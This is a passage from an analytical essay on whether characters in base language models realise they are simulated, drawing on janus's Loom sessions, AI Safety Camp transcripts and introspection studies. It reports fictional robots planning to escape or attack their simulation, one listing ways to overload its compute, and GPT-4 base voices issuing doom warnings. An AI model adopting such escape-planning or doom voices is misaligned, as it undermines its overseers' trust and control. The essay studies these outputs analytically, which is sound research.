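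The name code-davinci-002 can't have helped the model much, because its training data ended before anything by that name was public. The name was an unfamiliar label that looked like it belonged to a piece of software. A likely poem about humans by unfamiliar software draws on science fiction and other people's ideas of a sad robot.

A poet writing in PN Review (2024), a British poetry magazine, makes a harsher version of this argument. He calls the book a precise copy of humanity's baseless guesses about how an AI would write poetry. He also finds its idea of AI inconsistent, since the speaker is a machine with feelings in one poem but can neither know nor feel in a slightly later one.

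This contradiction is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. Each poem is a separate sample, connected to the others only through any earlier poems the editors put in the prompt, so two poems that disagree are like two characters who disagree. A contradiction within one poem would be better evidence of a confused speaker, but 190 words leave little room to develop a thought and then abandon it. The book is therefore a poor test of whether the characters are consistent or inconsistent.

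The *PN Review* essayist found the collection "exquisitely boring", while Sharon Olds, a Pulitzer Prize-winning poet, told the editors that the poems were good enough to get the model onto the waiting list of a creative writing programme. Both were judging the quality of the verse, and a speaker can write good verse and still be entirely wrong about the condition it describes.

### code-davinci-002: an essay about a machine called Echo

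"Language Ex Machina" is a better test of accuracy. Code-davinci-002 wrote this long philosophical essay in Loom, where janus chose the branches and made occasional small edits. The prompt was the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" and a block-quote symbol. It mentions neither AI nor language models, although the heading connects language with computing.

The narrator proposes a model of language named Echo, a neural network that assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, draws one at random, and repeats the process with the longer text. Except that real models use tokens rather than whole words, this correctly describes how code-davinci-002 produced the essay. The essay states plainly what Quirrell describes in terms of spirits and ink.

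The narrator gets a detail wrong, claiming that the list is too big to look at and that the number of possible next words is astronomical. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which would fit in a book. The number of possible texts is astronomical, however, since even ten tokens allow 50,000^10, or about 10^47, different sequences.

The argument is more coherent than in the Harry Potter chapter. The narrator moves from symbols to maps, then to models, then to random sampling, and argues that each word the machine draws destroys the alternatives it could have drawn. Some terms change meaning, such as Echo, which is first an imaginary world implied by a body of text and later the machine that decodes the text.

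The essay is much less accurate about facts outside the theory. It credits the mathematician Georg Cantor with a saying of Hegel's, and places Borges's famous map in Uqbar, which comes from a different Borges story. It cites an "Appendix F" to Richard Feynman's memoirs, but Feynman wrote his Appendix F for the report on the *Challenger* disaster. Janus warns readers that not everything in the essay is literally true and that most of its links lead nowhere.

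The essay is hard to place on the scale of lucidity, because the narrator describes the right process but presents Echo as a machine of his own. He speaks as a theorist, and nothing in his description requires him to be the model's product. In another passage, which janus quotes as the author's own words, the text describes itself as "an intelligence dreaming about its own powers and possibilities", but it doesn't mention a language model. A lenient judge would combine the two passages and award degree 4. A strict judge would want one speaker to make both claims about itself, and would stop at degree 2.

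Janus did much to shape the essay, steering towards a group of ideas that already seemed real, some of which later appeared in janus's "Simulators", and refusing to continue any text that made no sense. The correct account of sampling may have been one of several that the model offered. But janus could only choose it because the model had produced it, and in that sense the essay shows that code-davinci-002 could describe its own workings literally and at length.

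### GPT-4 base: a theory rebuilt

The main evidence for GPT-4 base is janus's account, which includes no transcripts. Janus's most specific claim is that the model reconstructed the core ideas of "Simulators" from a description of GPT models and an imitation of janus's voice.

The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a selection of janus's writings, names two ideas as probably the most important. The first is that a model trained purely on prediction is a simulator, because it stands in for whatever process would have produced the next word. The second is that the model generates a multiverse, because the text usually doesn't show which process produced it, so the model has to allow for many.

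Janus lists four ideas that GPT-4 base reached by itself. The first is an idealised end point of training on prediction alone. The second is that a model at that point would have no aim except to match reality as closely as possible, and the third is that the characters it portrays could still have any goals. The fourth is that a prompt makes an AI by elimination, with each detail of the story ruling out some possible speakers until one remains.

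According to janus, GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 base model had also rediscovered ideas from "Simulators", but they needed far more steering and generally reached the ideas only through metaphor. "Language Ex Machina" partly supports this. Its narrator describes the sampling loop literally but uses wave functions and ghosts to express the comparison with physics, which is central to "Simulators". By 2021, many public explanations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 described the loop, but far fewer made the comparison. The older model used metaphor for the idea it had to work out, but not for the one it could have read. If janus is right, GPT-4 base could describe both literally.

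"Simulators" appeared in September 2022, about a year after GPT-4's training data largely ends, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it. But janus had published earlier pieces on language models, and a model good at recognising authors could have drawn on them. The prompt also steered the model, since it contained assignment instructions and a text by janus, and janus had to add a paragraph to point the model in a good direction.

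Janus is also the person most likely to recognise these ideas in an ambiguous passage. A fairer test would give both models the same prompt, shuffle their unselected continuations and ask readers who know "Simulators" to mark which ideas appear in each, without knowing which model wrote it.

Janus remarked that all four continuations at a fork were often good. This is better evidence of consistency than any finished text, because choosing among branches hides differences in consistency. Suppose each continuation keeps to the line of thought with probability q, and a text consists of ten continuations. If nobody chooses, the whole text keeps to it with probability q^10. If a user can pick from four continuations each time, the probability is (1 − (1 − q)^4)^10.

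| Chance that one continuation keeps to the line of thought | All four do so | Ten in a row, nobody choosing | Ten in a row, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 84% | 50% | 17% | 99% |

The second model would finish a consistent text about 180 times as often as the first on its own, but less than twice as often with a user choosing among continuations. Readers who compare published Loom stories could therefore miss most of a real gain in consistency that the user would notice immediately. This may be why janus found the step to GPT-4 base much bigger than the one from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002.

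A few lines of text that probably come from GPT-4 base have since become public. In May 2024, the radio programme *This American Life* broadcast an interview in which Rich read out mock headlines written by an unreleased model newer than code-davinci-002. His friend at OpenAI had sent them to him. One was "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be." Gwern argues by elimination that this model was GPT-4 base, since the ChatGPT models of the time didn't write like that. The headlines are fluent and funny, but they contain no character who could become lucid.

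### Ominous warnings

The session that rebuilt "Simulators" produced a theory of language models but hardly any lucidity. According to janus, when GPT-4 base produced openly self-aware text, the text often came with "ominous warnings". The voice might say that this was cursed technology that understood itself, or that building the interface had been a mistake and would end the world. It might also call itself an empty nightmare and say that janus would become one too if janus kept reading.

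A voice that calls itself technology and mentions the interface is more accurate about its situation than Quirrell. It correctly places itself inside a tool the reader is using, which is at least degree 2 and close to degree 3. Its other claims are much less accurate, since nothing about next-token prediction implies a curse and Loom has not ended the world. None of the warnings janus lists explains how the text is produced.

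Genre could explain much of this. In human fiction, a document that knows it is a document and addresses its reader is very often a cursed book or a haunted tape. When generated text starts to address its reader this way, a horror story is one of the likelier continuations, and horror stories often contain warnings. Writing about AI also often describes catastrophe. The grim poems of code-davinci-002 fit the same explanation.

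Janus considers another possibility when discussing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4 and became notorious in early 2023 for its erratic outbursts. Perhaps base models in a certain range of capability perceive that something is wrong with their world but can't fully understand what. They would be "too lucid not to see the matrix", janus writes, but not lucid enough to find a way out. Janus adds that this may be specific to GPT-4.

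If the distress comes from partial understanding, a more capable model's lucid characters should be calmer and describe the mechanism more accurately. If it comes from genre, the mood should depend on the kind of story, and a lucid character in a light comedy should be no more frightened than anyone else in it. A tester could test this by writing the same moment of realisation into a comedy, a horror story and a scientific memoir, and having the model continue each many times.

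### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

GPT-4 base seems to improve on GPT-3 mostly in its general command of technical subjects. Janus noticed this across technical topics, including ideas from alignment research, which the model used correctly. A model that is better at explaining technical topics will also be better at explaining how language models work. The best reported result, the rebuilding of "Simulators", is a theory set out in the voice of a human researcher, who didn't need to know that a machine was producing the text. Where characters did speak about themselves, janus describes warnings and nightmares but doesn't report a better account of how the model works.

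Nathan Labenz saw the same general improvement. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, by his account for 80 hours a week over two months, and judged that it matched experts on many routine tasks. The version he describes had already been through post-training, so his account supports the gain in knowledge but is not evidence about the base model's characters.

A controlled comparison could separate gains in self-description from general gains in explaining technical subjects. Characters in stories from an older and a newer model would explain either how a language model writes or something unrelated but equally technical, such as how a jet engine works, and judges would mark the explanations for accuracy. The gain specific to self-description is then (S₂ − S₁) − (T₂ − T₁), where S is the average mark for explaining language models, T is the average mark for the other subject, and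 1 and 2 stand for the older and newer model. If S rose from 20 to 70 and T from 30 to 80, the specific gain would be zero. Both subjects would need similar coverage in the training data, which is hard to arrange because writing about language models grew so quickly.

Even a high mark on such a test would only show knowledge of language models in general. A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed a stricter test, in which the model predicts what GPT-3 would write in response to a prompt such as "say something about cookies", and the prediction is compared with GPT-3's actual output. To pass, a character would have to know something about the particular model generating her, whereas she could explain next-token prediction from textbook knowledge alone.

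## How long the awareness lasts

A character can describe her situation correctly and forget it a paragraph later. Persistence is the share of lucid characters who still hold and use their belief about their situation a set number of tokens later in an uncurated run.

A lucid character still counts as believing that her world is text as long as nothing she says or does assumes otherwise. She uses the belief when she says or does something that would make no sense without it. A lighthouse keeper who has decided that her stairs are only a sentence might not mention it again for a page, and a reader couldn't tell whether she still believes it. If she then stops climbing to wait for the next sentence, the reader can tell that she does.

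Small differences in how often characters lose awareness become large over a few hundred tokens. Suppose that a lucid character has a 20% chance of losing awareness in every 100 tokens in one model and a 5% chance in another. After 500 tokens, about 33% (0.8^5) of the first model's characters are still lucid, compared with about 77% of the second's. Half of the characters have lost awareness after about 310 tokens in the first model and about 1,350 in the second. The chance probably isn't constant in real text, since a model is more likely to continue a character's awareness after a page of the character talking about being simulated, so a tester should check at several distances.

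Curation hides this difference as thoroughly as it hides differences in consistency. If a user chose among four continuations at each step and picked one that kept the character lucid whenever there was one, even the model that loses the awareness sooner would still have lucid characters after 500 tokens in 99% of stories.

Persistence takes far fewer runs to test than readiness, because a tester can write the realisation into the prompt so that every run begins with a lucid character. About 20 runs of each model would usually be enough to tell 33% from 77%. The result would apply only to characters who are told in the prompt. A character who works it out for herself may stay lucid longer, because the text leading up to her discovery is already about the subject.

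Generating the runs is simple. The LessWrong post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* describes a test in which the base version of DeepSeek v3.1, an open Chinese model, continued each of three prompts 50 times at temperature 1, for up to 2,000 tokens. The prompts introduced conversations with imaginary future assistants and weren't meant to test lucidity. Many of the runs were incoherent, so anyone testing persistence would have to decide beforehand how to score a character whose story stops making sense.

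### The AI Safety Camp sessions

The most detailed report on how long the awareness lasts comes from AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects. One 2023 team worked on cyborgism, which means using a language model to extend one's own thinking while humans do the planning. OpenAI gave researchers access to code-davinci-002, and Conjecture lent the team Bonsai, its successor to Loom.

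Chakrabarti, a member of the team, thought getting characters to realise they were simulated would be an enjoyable way for researchers to learn to handle a base model. His transcripts were left out of the team's joint post, *The Compleat Cybornaut*, because they weren't conclusive enough. He says calling the sessions experiments would suggest too much rigour.

He suspected that the realisation might be a "relatively broad attractor basin", a region of possible texts that many different stories drift into. But the characters usually dropped the idea unless he prompted them further or pruned heavily. He writes that they weren't "committed" to it and didn't begin to act on it. If both impressions are right, stories drift easily both into and out of the basin.

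He wrote the Trurl and Klapaucius prompt to see whether characters could do better. After Trurl announces that they are simulated, Klapaucius agrees and asks for the most important implication, phrased as a question. In case that is too dull, he also asks what mischief they might use to probe the edges of the simulation. Trurl says this whets his appetite, and the model continues from there. The prompt therefore gives the characters both the belief that they are simulated and an invitation to act on it.

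On the first branch, the two robots do use their belief that they are in a simulation. Trurl reasons that the simulation must be at least a few hundred cycles old and proposes turning against it. Klapaucius calls this madness, because success would wipe out everything they know. Trurl admits it may be a suicide mission, and they agree the time has come. The exchange contains a plan, an objection that depends on the belief, and a decision, but it is under 200 words and stops before either robot acts.

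The belief is weaker on the second branch. Trurl suggests they "assume" that the program they are playing with came out of a successful experiment, and Klapaucius calls this a bold presumption but agrees to play along. Within a few lines, they are treating what they knew for certain in the prompt as the premise of a game, although they go on to discuss a means of escape.

The third branch is much longer. The robots joke about what to call their grand experiment, boast about their computing hardware, and move through headed sections on prediction and interference between universes. They keep talking about how much reality to put into the process, but neither says again that he is simulated. The closest they come is to call themselves imperfect players in a plausible world. The branch breaks off partway through a nonsensical passage about beams and planes.

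In his notes on this branch, Chakrabarti sees further steps towards planning an escape in one reading, and in another suspects that the model is imitating Lem's style and has lost any thread of planning. Two judges could easily disagree in the same way, so a test of persistence needs a scoring rule that doesn't count simulation vocabulary as belief.

The longest-lasting lucid characters in Chakrabarti's notes came from ChatGPT's continuation of the first branch. It had Trurl and Klapaucius study the simulation's weaknesses, then listed seven experiments, such as building paradoxes or overloading the simulation's computing resources. Chakrabarti noticed that it soon stopped producing new ideas and began nearly repeating whole paragraphs, so he had to prompt it to move on. When he asked how Klapaucius would carry out one of the proposals, ChatGPT answered as the assistant instead of the character,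 referring to "a modern-day AI like myself".

### One realisation, two sequels

In the lawsuit prompt, the speakers, Blueshell and Greenstalk, don't know that they are simulated. The two branches that Chakrabarti published are identical up to the point where Greenstalk asks whether they are in a simulation and Blueshell says yes, so they show one realisation with two continuations.

In the first sequel, Greenstalk insists that she is real because she has a body, feels pain and can die. Blueshell replies that she is a character in a story that the AI is writing "right now". This reaches degree 2, and a lenient judge might give it degree 3, since an AI that writes stories is a machine that produces language. By the end, Greenstalk asks what the AI wants with their species, which takes the simulation for granted.

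The quarrel probably helped the belief last. Each time Greenstalk denied it, Blueshell stated it again, so it was never more than a few lines back in the text. The published transcript ends mid-argument, so it gives only a minimum for how long the awareness lasted.

In the second sequel, Blueshell connects the simulation to the lawsuit. The plaintiffs want to return to real life, but the defence warns that if they win and learn the truth, the simulation will stop and they will die. It says they should keep pretending. This is the most inventive use of the belief in any of the transcripts, although Chakrabarti thinks the model may have memorised the argument. Blueshell then says that people in the simulation could signal to the outside by building an AI that makes a lot of money.

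From there, the conversation turns to a profitable company, its shareholders, what an AI should aim for, and whether humans or money are to blame for the state of the planet. Greenstalk complains that Blueshell is getting away from the original story, but he doesn't return to it. The dialogue ends in a loop about whether humans need money to be happy. By a rough count, the characters discuss the simulation for about 500 words after discovering it and talk for about 800 words without mentioning it.

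Chakrabarti expanded whichever branches he found interesting or well written. The simulation theme appeared in one or two of them about six levels into the tree, and after that he tended to favour those branches. This should have made the awareness last longer than in an uncurated run, so its loss looks like good evidence that it is short-lived. But he also calls the turn to money "quite good", and his liking for it may have helped lead the story away from the simulation. Only uncurated runs from the moment of discovery could show which preference had the larger effect.

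### Why characters drop the subject

Chakrabarti suggests that characters forget because base models tend to jump around, particularly at high temperatures. That may explain some cases, but he ran most of the lawsuit sessions at temperatures between 0.75 and 0.95, which is moderate for fiction.

He gave another explanation in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)*, which he wrote in June 2023 under his LessWrong name, ukc10014. As a branch grows longer, the original prompt drops out of the context, and the model relies too heavily on its own output. It may start to rant, repeat itself or go off track, so for philosophical work he preferred many short branches to a few long ones.

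The context limit can't explain why the characters in the lawsuit dropped their discovery, because the whole transcript is roughly 2,500 tokens long and code-davinci-002 could take in about 8,000. A more likely cause is that each new line about money makes another one more probable, while a discovery several hundred words back has less and less influence on what comes next.

Researchers have measured something similar in chat models and call it persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which the chat model LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself and drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspect that the instructions at the start influence the model less and less as the conversation grows.

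These findings make forgetting in base models more plausible, but the comparison is limited because base models have no usual manner to return to. A chat model that loses its assigned role often goes back to its usual manner, as ChatGPT did when it began to speak as an AI in the Trurl session. In a base model, a character who forgets that she is simulated can turn into almost anyone.

Lucidity may not be unusual in how long it lasts. *The Compleat Cybornaut* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 can produce statements that suggest plans, intentions or a personality, but tend not to follow up on them over long interactions. A useful control would be to give some characters a strange belief unrelated to simulation, such as being the lost daughter of a duke, and measure how long they keep it. If this belief and lucidity both lasted longer in a newer model, the gain would be in general coherence rather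 than in anything specific to lucidity.

### GPT-4 base: harder to steer

Janus's account in the LessWrong thread *impressions from base gpt 4* suggests that GPT-4 base might have kept characters lucid for longer than earlier base models did. Once the model had settled on an interpretation of a prompt, choosing branches or adding a contradictory detail did not easily change its direction. Janus could nearly always get earlier base models to an outcome that seemed possible, but with GPT-4 base, choosing branches was sometimes not enough.

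Janus compares this to using a chat model with a fixed style, except that the resistance to change is specific to one text and its interpretation. Janus usually reread the prompt and thought the model's interpretation was right. Lazy attempts at steering mostly failed, but with enough effort janus could have steered the model towards almost any coherent target.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives limited evidence from other users that GPT-4 base was harder to steer than its predecessors. It reports that OpenAI left the base model out of its comparisons because expert testers had found it hard to use effectively to bring out the behaviours they were looking for. But people who are used to chatbots find any base model difficult, so the testers' trouble may not be specific to GPT-4 base.

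In the same thread, gwern attributed both the model's stubbornness and its intolerance of flaws to "much sharper, stronger priors", meaning firmer expectations about any text.

An example with invented figures shows how this could affect a lucid character. Suppose a woman in a story has realised that she is text, and the next line, in which she butters toast as if nothing had happened, is 50 times as likely in a realist novel as in a story about simulation. If a weaker model's predictions favoured the simulation story by 10 to 1 before that line, they favour the realist novel by 5 to 1 after it, and she carries on with breakfast without mentioning what she realised. A stronger model that had favoured the simulation story by 1,000 to 1 would still favour it by 20 to 1, and she may well show her awareness again, perhaps by remarking on the toast.

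The explanation is plausible, but gwern based it on janus's description and not on sessions with the model, so its agreement with that description isn't independent evidence. Sharper expectations could also have the opposite effect, because a model that learns more from every detail might learn more from the toast too.

Stubbornness should also make ordinary characters less likely to become lucid. Suppose that in every 100 tokens, an ordinary character has a 1% chance of becoming lucid and a lucid character has a 20% chance of becoming ordinary again. Over a long text, characters are lucid 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%, of the time, in episodes that last 500 tokens on average. If a more stubborn model halves both chances, its characters are lucid just as much of the time, but in half as many episodes, each twice as long. A user who remembers the long episodes would call this model's characters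 more lucid, while one who counts how many characters become lucid would call them less lucid.

Janus also reports that GPT-4 base imitated janus's voice and opinions well, but that the voice drifted when janus stopped choosing only things janus might say. On some branches, it began to sound like continental philosophy. The model may therefore keep writing the same kind of document while the speaker changes, and a lucid character needs both to stay the same.

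Janus gives no figure for how long any GPT-4 base character stayed lucid. The expectation that they stay lucid longer is based on the model's general stubbornness.

### Contradictions, scoldings and early endings

Code-davinci-002's habit of folding contradictions into a more surreal story also matters for how long the awareness lasts. Gaspode, a user janus quotes on this habit, found that it made the model easier to move from one kind of text to another. Gaspode says GPT-4 base seemed instead to "shine through" contradictions, but admits that the difference is hard to put into words.

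A story can continue by absorbing contradictions, but its characters may not keep their beliefs. Events in a surreal story don't need to follow from one another, so a character who has learned that she is simulated can simply go on to the next odd event. The third Trurl branch reads this way. Each new absurdity fits the tone, and the fact that the robots are simulated gradually stops mattering.

GPT-4 base scolded janus and ended the document several times, so nothing came after the scolding. Janus probably missed other endings, since janus usually skimmed past empty branches.

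In *little bobby endoftext*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini guesses that to a base model the end-of-document token just marks where a document stops. If so, producing it is a prediction that nothing more follows.

Such an ending could count as lasting awareness, because the voice that complains about generated text keeps believing what it noticed until the last word. Ending the document might even be the only action available to it, which would make it more committed than Chakrabarti's characters, who talked about attacking the simulation but never began.

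But the voice probably didn't end the document itself. An angry remark about worthless text is often the last thing in a document, as when a reader posts a complaint or an editor abandons a draft, so a good predictor would end there whatever the speaker believed. And if the voice is a commentator's, there was no lucid character to persist.

Measured persistence depends heavily on how the tester counts documents that end early. Suppose 100 characters become lucid, and 500 tokens later 30 are still using the belief, 45 have dropped it, and 25 were in documents that had already ended. Persistence is 30% if those endings count as failures, 55% if they count as successes, and 40% if they are excluded. Excluding them would be fair only if documents ended at random, but GPT-4 base tended to end documents after incoherent text, which is also where a character is most likely to drop the belief.

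Under the definition used here, a document that ends early counts against persistence, because no character is left at 500 tokens to hold the belief. A comparison between models should report early endings separately from forgetting. Otherwise code-davinci-002, whose characters wander off the subject, and GPT-4 base, whose documents stop, could get the same score for different reasons.

With an open base model, a tester could also check whether the awareness would have continued past an early ending by setting the probability of the end-of-document token to zero and letting the text run on. If the voice keeps complaining about the text for another 500 tokens, the ending had cut short a lasting awareness, whereas a return to a story within a few lines means the awareness was about to lapse anyway.

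## Open base models since 2024: user reports and controlled tests

No one appears to have published a dated, first-hand comparison of lucid characters in Llama 3.1 405B base and GPT-4 base, whether of how readily they appear, how much sense they make or how long they stay lucid. Any ranking of the two models on these measures is therefore a guess. Because 405B base is open, its users could have published prompts, transcripts and counts at any time since July 2024, and researchers with access to GPT-4 base could have compared them with their own sessions.

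### What users have written about 405B base

Loom users took up Llama 3.1 405B base. The first entry in the community guide *Getting Started with Base Models* is a hosted copy that newcomers can try in a web browser, and the guide also mentions a plugin that turns the note-taking program Obsidian into a loom. Its example of a base model to run at home is a compressed Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, about 400 times smaller, so a post that mentions only "Llama base" could be about either model.

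Hosted copies have since become scarcer. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, listed 405B base from 2 August 2024, and the model lost its last provider there on 16 April 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Llama 3.1 405B (base)* (2024). Meta's weights are still public, but they take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

Users praise 405B base for imitating particular writers. One blogger wrote on LessWrong that a friend had spent a lot of time trying to get different models to copy the blogger's style, and had found that choosing 405B base mattered most. Another user pasted one of the blogger's posts into 405B base, added the word "Author:" and got back the right pseudonym, apart from some extra letters, on several attempts. This resembles janus's test of GPT-4 base with Gwern's comment, but neither user mentions a character who worked out that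 a machine was writing the text.

The report that comes closest to a lucid character in a 405B model is about a post-trained model, Hermes 3, which Nous Research and Lambda built from Llama 3.1 and announced in August 2024. Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier* describes an "Amnesia Mode" in the largest version. It appears when a user leaves the system prompt blank (where a developer normally tells a chat model what role to play) and asks "Who are you?" The character replies that its mind is a total blank and pleads with the user for any information about itself. SiliconANGLE's *Hermes 3, a super-creative version of open-source Llama 3.1 AI model* (2024) reported this as an existential crisis and quoted Lambda's researchers, who considered it anomalous behaviour that comes with scaling.

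The amnesiac isn't lucid. He says that he doesn't know who he is, but never that somebody is simulating, writing or generating him. A simpler explanation than scale is that the system prompt gave the model no role, and a person without a memory is a natural character to answer a question about identity when the prompt supplies none. Either way, the model had been through further training, so its behaviour can't count as a report on the base model.

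The LessWrong post *Minimal Prompt Induction of Self-Talk in Base LLMs* describes what base models write when the prompt contains almost nothing. Some prompts led to loops about poems. A single line in which a user says hello led to grammatical fragments, such as "The assistant is the name of the assistant." The post concludes that base models "lack coherent self-organization", while fine-tuned models keep to a role. This is a fair description of the output and fits the idea that a base model has no default speaker. But it is poor evidence about lucidity in fiction, because a greeting gives the model no story in which a character could notice something wrong.

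There seem to be no published first-hand reports of lucid characters in later open base models such as DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Trinity. The post on DeepSeek v3.1's imaginary assistants had a different purpose. The lack of reports could mean that the characters are rare in these models or that people who see them no longer bother to post, and no published evidence helps to decide between the two.

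### An early test of knowledge from training

Researchers had begun to test one part of lucidity before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can use facts that appeared only in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German. They then prompted the models to reply as one of those chatbots, without examples or a reminder of the description. The models could do this only if the training text worded each description in many different ways. Larger models did better.

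A character at degree 3 needs a similar skill. A Victorian story doesn't mention language models, so the idea that one is writing the page has to come from training, and the model has to apply it to the story unprompted. Berglund and colleagues' result is therefore the closest thing to a measurement showing that a component of lucidity increases with model size. The evidence is still indirect, because the experimenters supplied the facts and the models never had to work out what kind of process had produced a text.

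### Entropy as a measure of certainty

Later tests have asked whether a model responds differently to its own writing than to other writing. Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, a number for how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is zero if the model is sure of the next token. If it spreads its probability evenly over n tokens, entropy is the natural logarithm of n, measured in nats, so e^H is the effective number of options. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of 405B, the median was 0.02 nats (about 1 effective option per token) on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats (almost 6) on ordinary web text.

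A tester can calculate entropy directly from the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on whether any speaker in the text is inclined to talk about machines, as it would if the tester asked the model what it recognises.

### Llama 3.1 70B and its own answers

G. and Lindsey asked five post-trained models the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what consciousness is. The models were Llama 3.1 70B and four from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. G. and Lindsey then ran all the answers through Llama 3.1 70B in three formats: as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text without chat markers.

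The post-trained Llama had clearly lower entropy on its own answers than on any others in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn. Llama's answers might have been easy for any model to predict, so G. and Lindsey repeated the test with each of the five models as the reader. Each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had no such gap, and the format affected its results only modestly.

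The base model's result is weaker than it looks. Both models processed the same answers, and the post-trained Llama had written the ones that counted as the base model's "own". Even a base model that responded strongly to its own writing might have shown no effect in this test.

OLMo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides some of this missing evidence. Its developers published the model at each stage of training, and G. and Lindsey compared each stage's entropy on its own text with its entropy on the other models' answers. The base stage had essentially no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the gap appeared only in the assistant's turn, and in the other two formats the model was less certain on its own text. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than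 rejected ones, the gap appeared in all three formats. A final stage of reinforcement learning widened it.

Among post-trained models, the gap also grew with size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats means about a third fewer effective options. G. and Lindsey didn't test any base model larger than 70B. Their results give no reason to expect a gap in 405B base, but they don't rule one out.

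### Whose text counts as the model's own

Even a post-trained model mostly treats text as its own when it fits one character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Asvin G. asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written certain one-sentence summaries of news articles. For its ordinary summaries, the model answered yes with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. G. also had the model write summaries in different roles and then judge them without a role. It claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. It was about as likely to claim summaries written by the base version of Llama as those it had written itself.

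This fits *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which describes post-training as refining one of a model's many characters, the Assistant. The post-trained Llama seems to recognise the Assistant's manner. A base model has no favoured character, so it's unclear which of its many voices it would have to recognise to pass the test.

An earlier experiment comes closer to what a lucid character would need, because it tested whether a model could tell its own writing from human writing. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery showed Llama 3 8B pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. The chat version was right about 66 to 73% of the time, even after they controlled for giveaways such as length, but the base version couldn't do it reliably. However, the model was small, and a base model may not continue a direct question with an answer.

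Chat models don't always pass such tests either. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a text and a list of the ten possible authors. The models named the right author 10.3 to 10.9% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. This conflicts with G.'s results for Llama, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, so it remains unclear how good chat models are at this.

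These models mostly guessed the names of famous models, as GPT-3 did when it followed a loop with a remark about GPT-2. A lucid character in a base model who says that ChatGPT is writing her has probably used the name that occurs most often in text about chatbots. She could be right that a language model is writing her and still name the wrong one. Even a correct name would be weak evidence that the model had recognised anything.

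### Concepts inserted into the model

A different kind of test checks whether a model is aware of what happens inside it. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that represents a concept such as bread, add the pattern to the activations while the model runs, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey introduced this test in 2025, using Anthropic's Claude models.

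In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a team that included researchers from Anthropic and MIT ran the concept injection test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used 500 concepts, explained the set-up in the prompt and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" In control trials they asked the same question but injected nothing. Because a base model has no chat format, they gave it the conversation as plain-text lines for a user and an assistant.

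| Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought when researchers inserted a concept | Reports a thought when they inserted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Post-trained | 10.8% | 0% |
| Post-trained, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model's figures cover insertions at several strengths, while the other two rows cover one fairly weak strength. For the last row, the researchers removed the pattern of activations behind the model's refusals, on the theory that post-training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

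The base model's answers give almost no information about whether researchers had inserted a thought. It said yes slightly less often when they had, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of an insertion by between 0.93 and 0.99. The post-trained model missed most insertions, but its rare "yes" could be trusted. With refusals suppressed, it detected far more of the real insertions but also raised a few false alarms, which shows how much the number of such reports depends on what a speaker is inclined to say.

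The results for OLMo 3.1 32B followed the same course as the entropy results for OLMo 3. The base model produced many false alarms. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reported thoughts 11.5 percentage points less often when a concept had been inserted than when none had. After DPO, it reported them 9.8 points more often when a concept had been inserted, with hardly any false alarms. Applying DPO directly to the base model gave a difference of 8.4 points. In Lindsey's original study, pretrained Claude models also reported thoughts that nobody had inserted, and none did better than chance.

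The team also asked the post-trained Gemma to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, or to continue a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob. The model had made no false reports in an ordinary chat, but it made them in both of these formats. A scene in which an AI examines its own mind is more interesting if the AI finds something there, and a model that continues stories will tend to write that it does. If a base model's character says she can feel the next word being chosen, she is probably saying it because it suits the scene.

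The control trials suggest a similar control for lucidity. The reports on lucid characters don't include a false-alarm rate, which is the share of characters who say they are simulated when a human wrote all the preceding text. A tester could take a few hundred pages of human-written fiction and a few hundred that 405B base had written from similar openings, have the model continue all of them, and count the lucid characters in both groups. If 6% of characters became lucid in each group, their remarks would not depend on whether the model or a human had written the preceding pages.

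### Why the reports survive these tests

None of this refutes the users who report lucid characters, because a character can infer that a machine generated the page without the model recognising its own output. The model needs only evidence on the page, such as a loop or a misplaced phone, and enough knowledge from training to make a suspicious remark a likely next line. If a user pasted a page of davinci's blunders into 405B base, a character might well conclude on the next page that a language model was writing her. She would be right, even though a different model had written the evidence. She could reach the same conclusion, for equally good reasons, if a skilled human parodist had written the first page.

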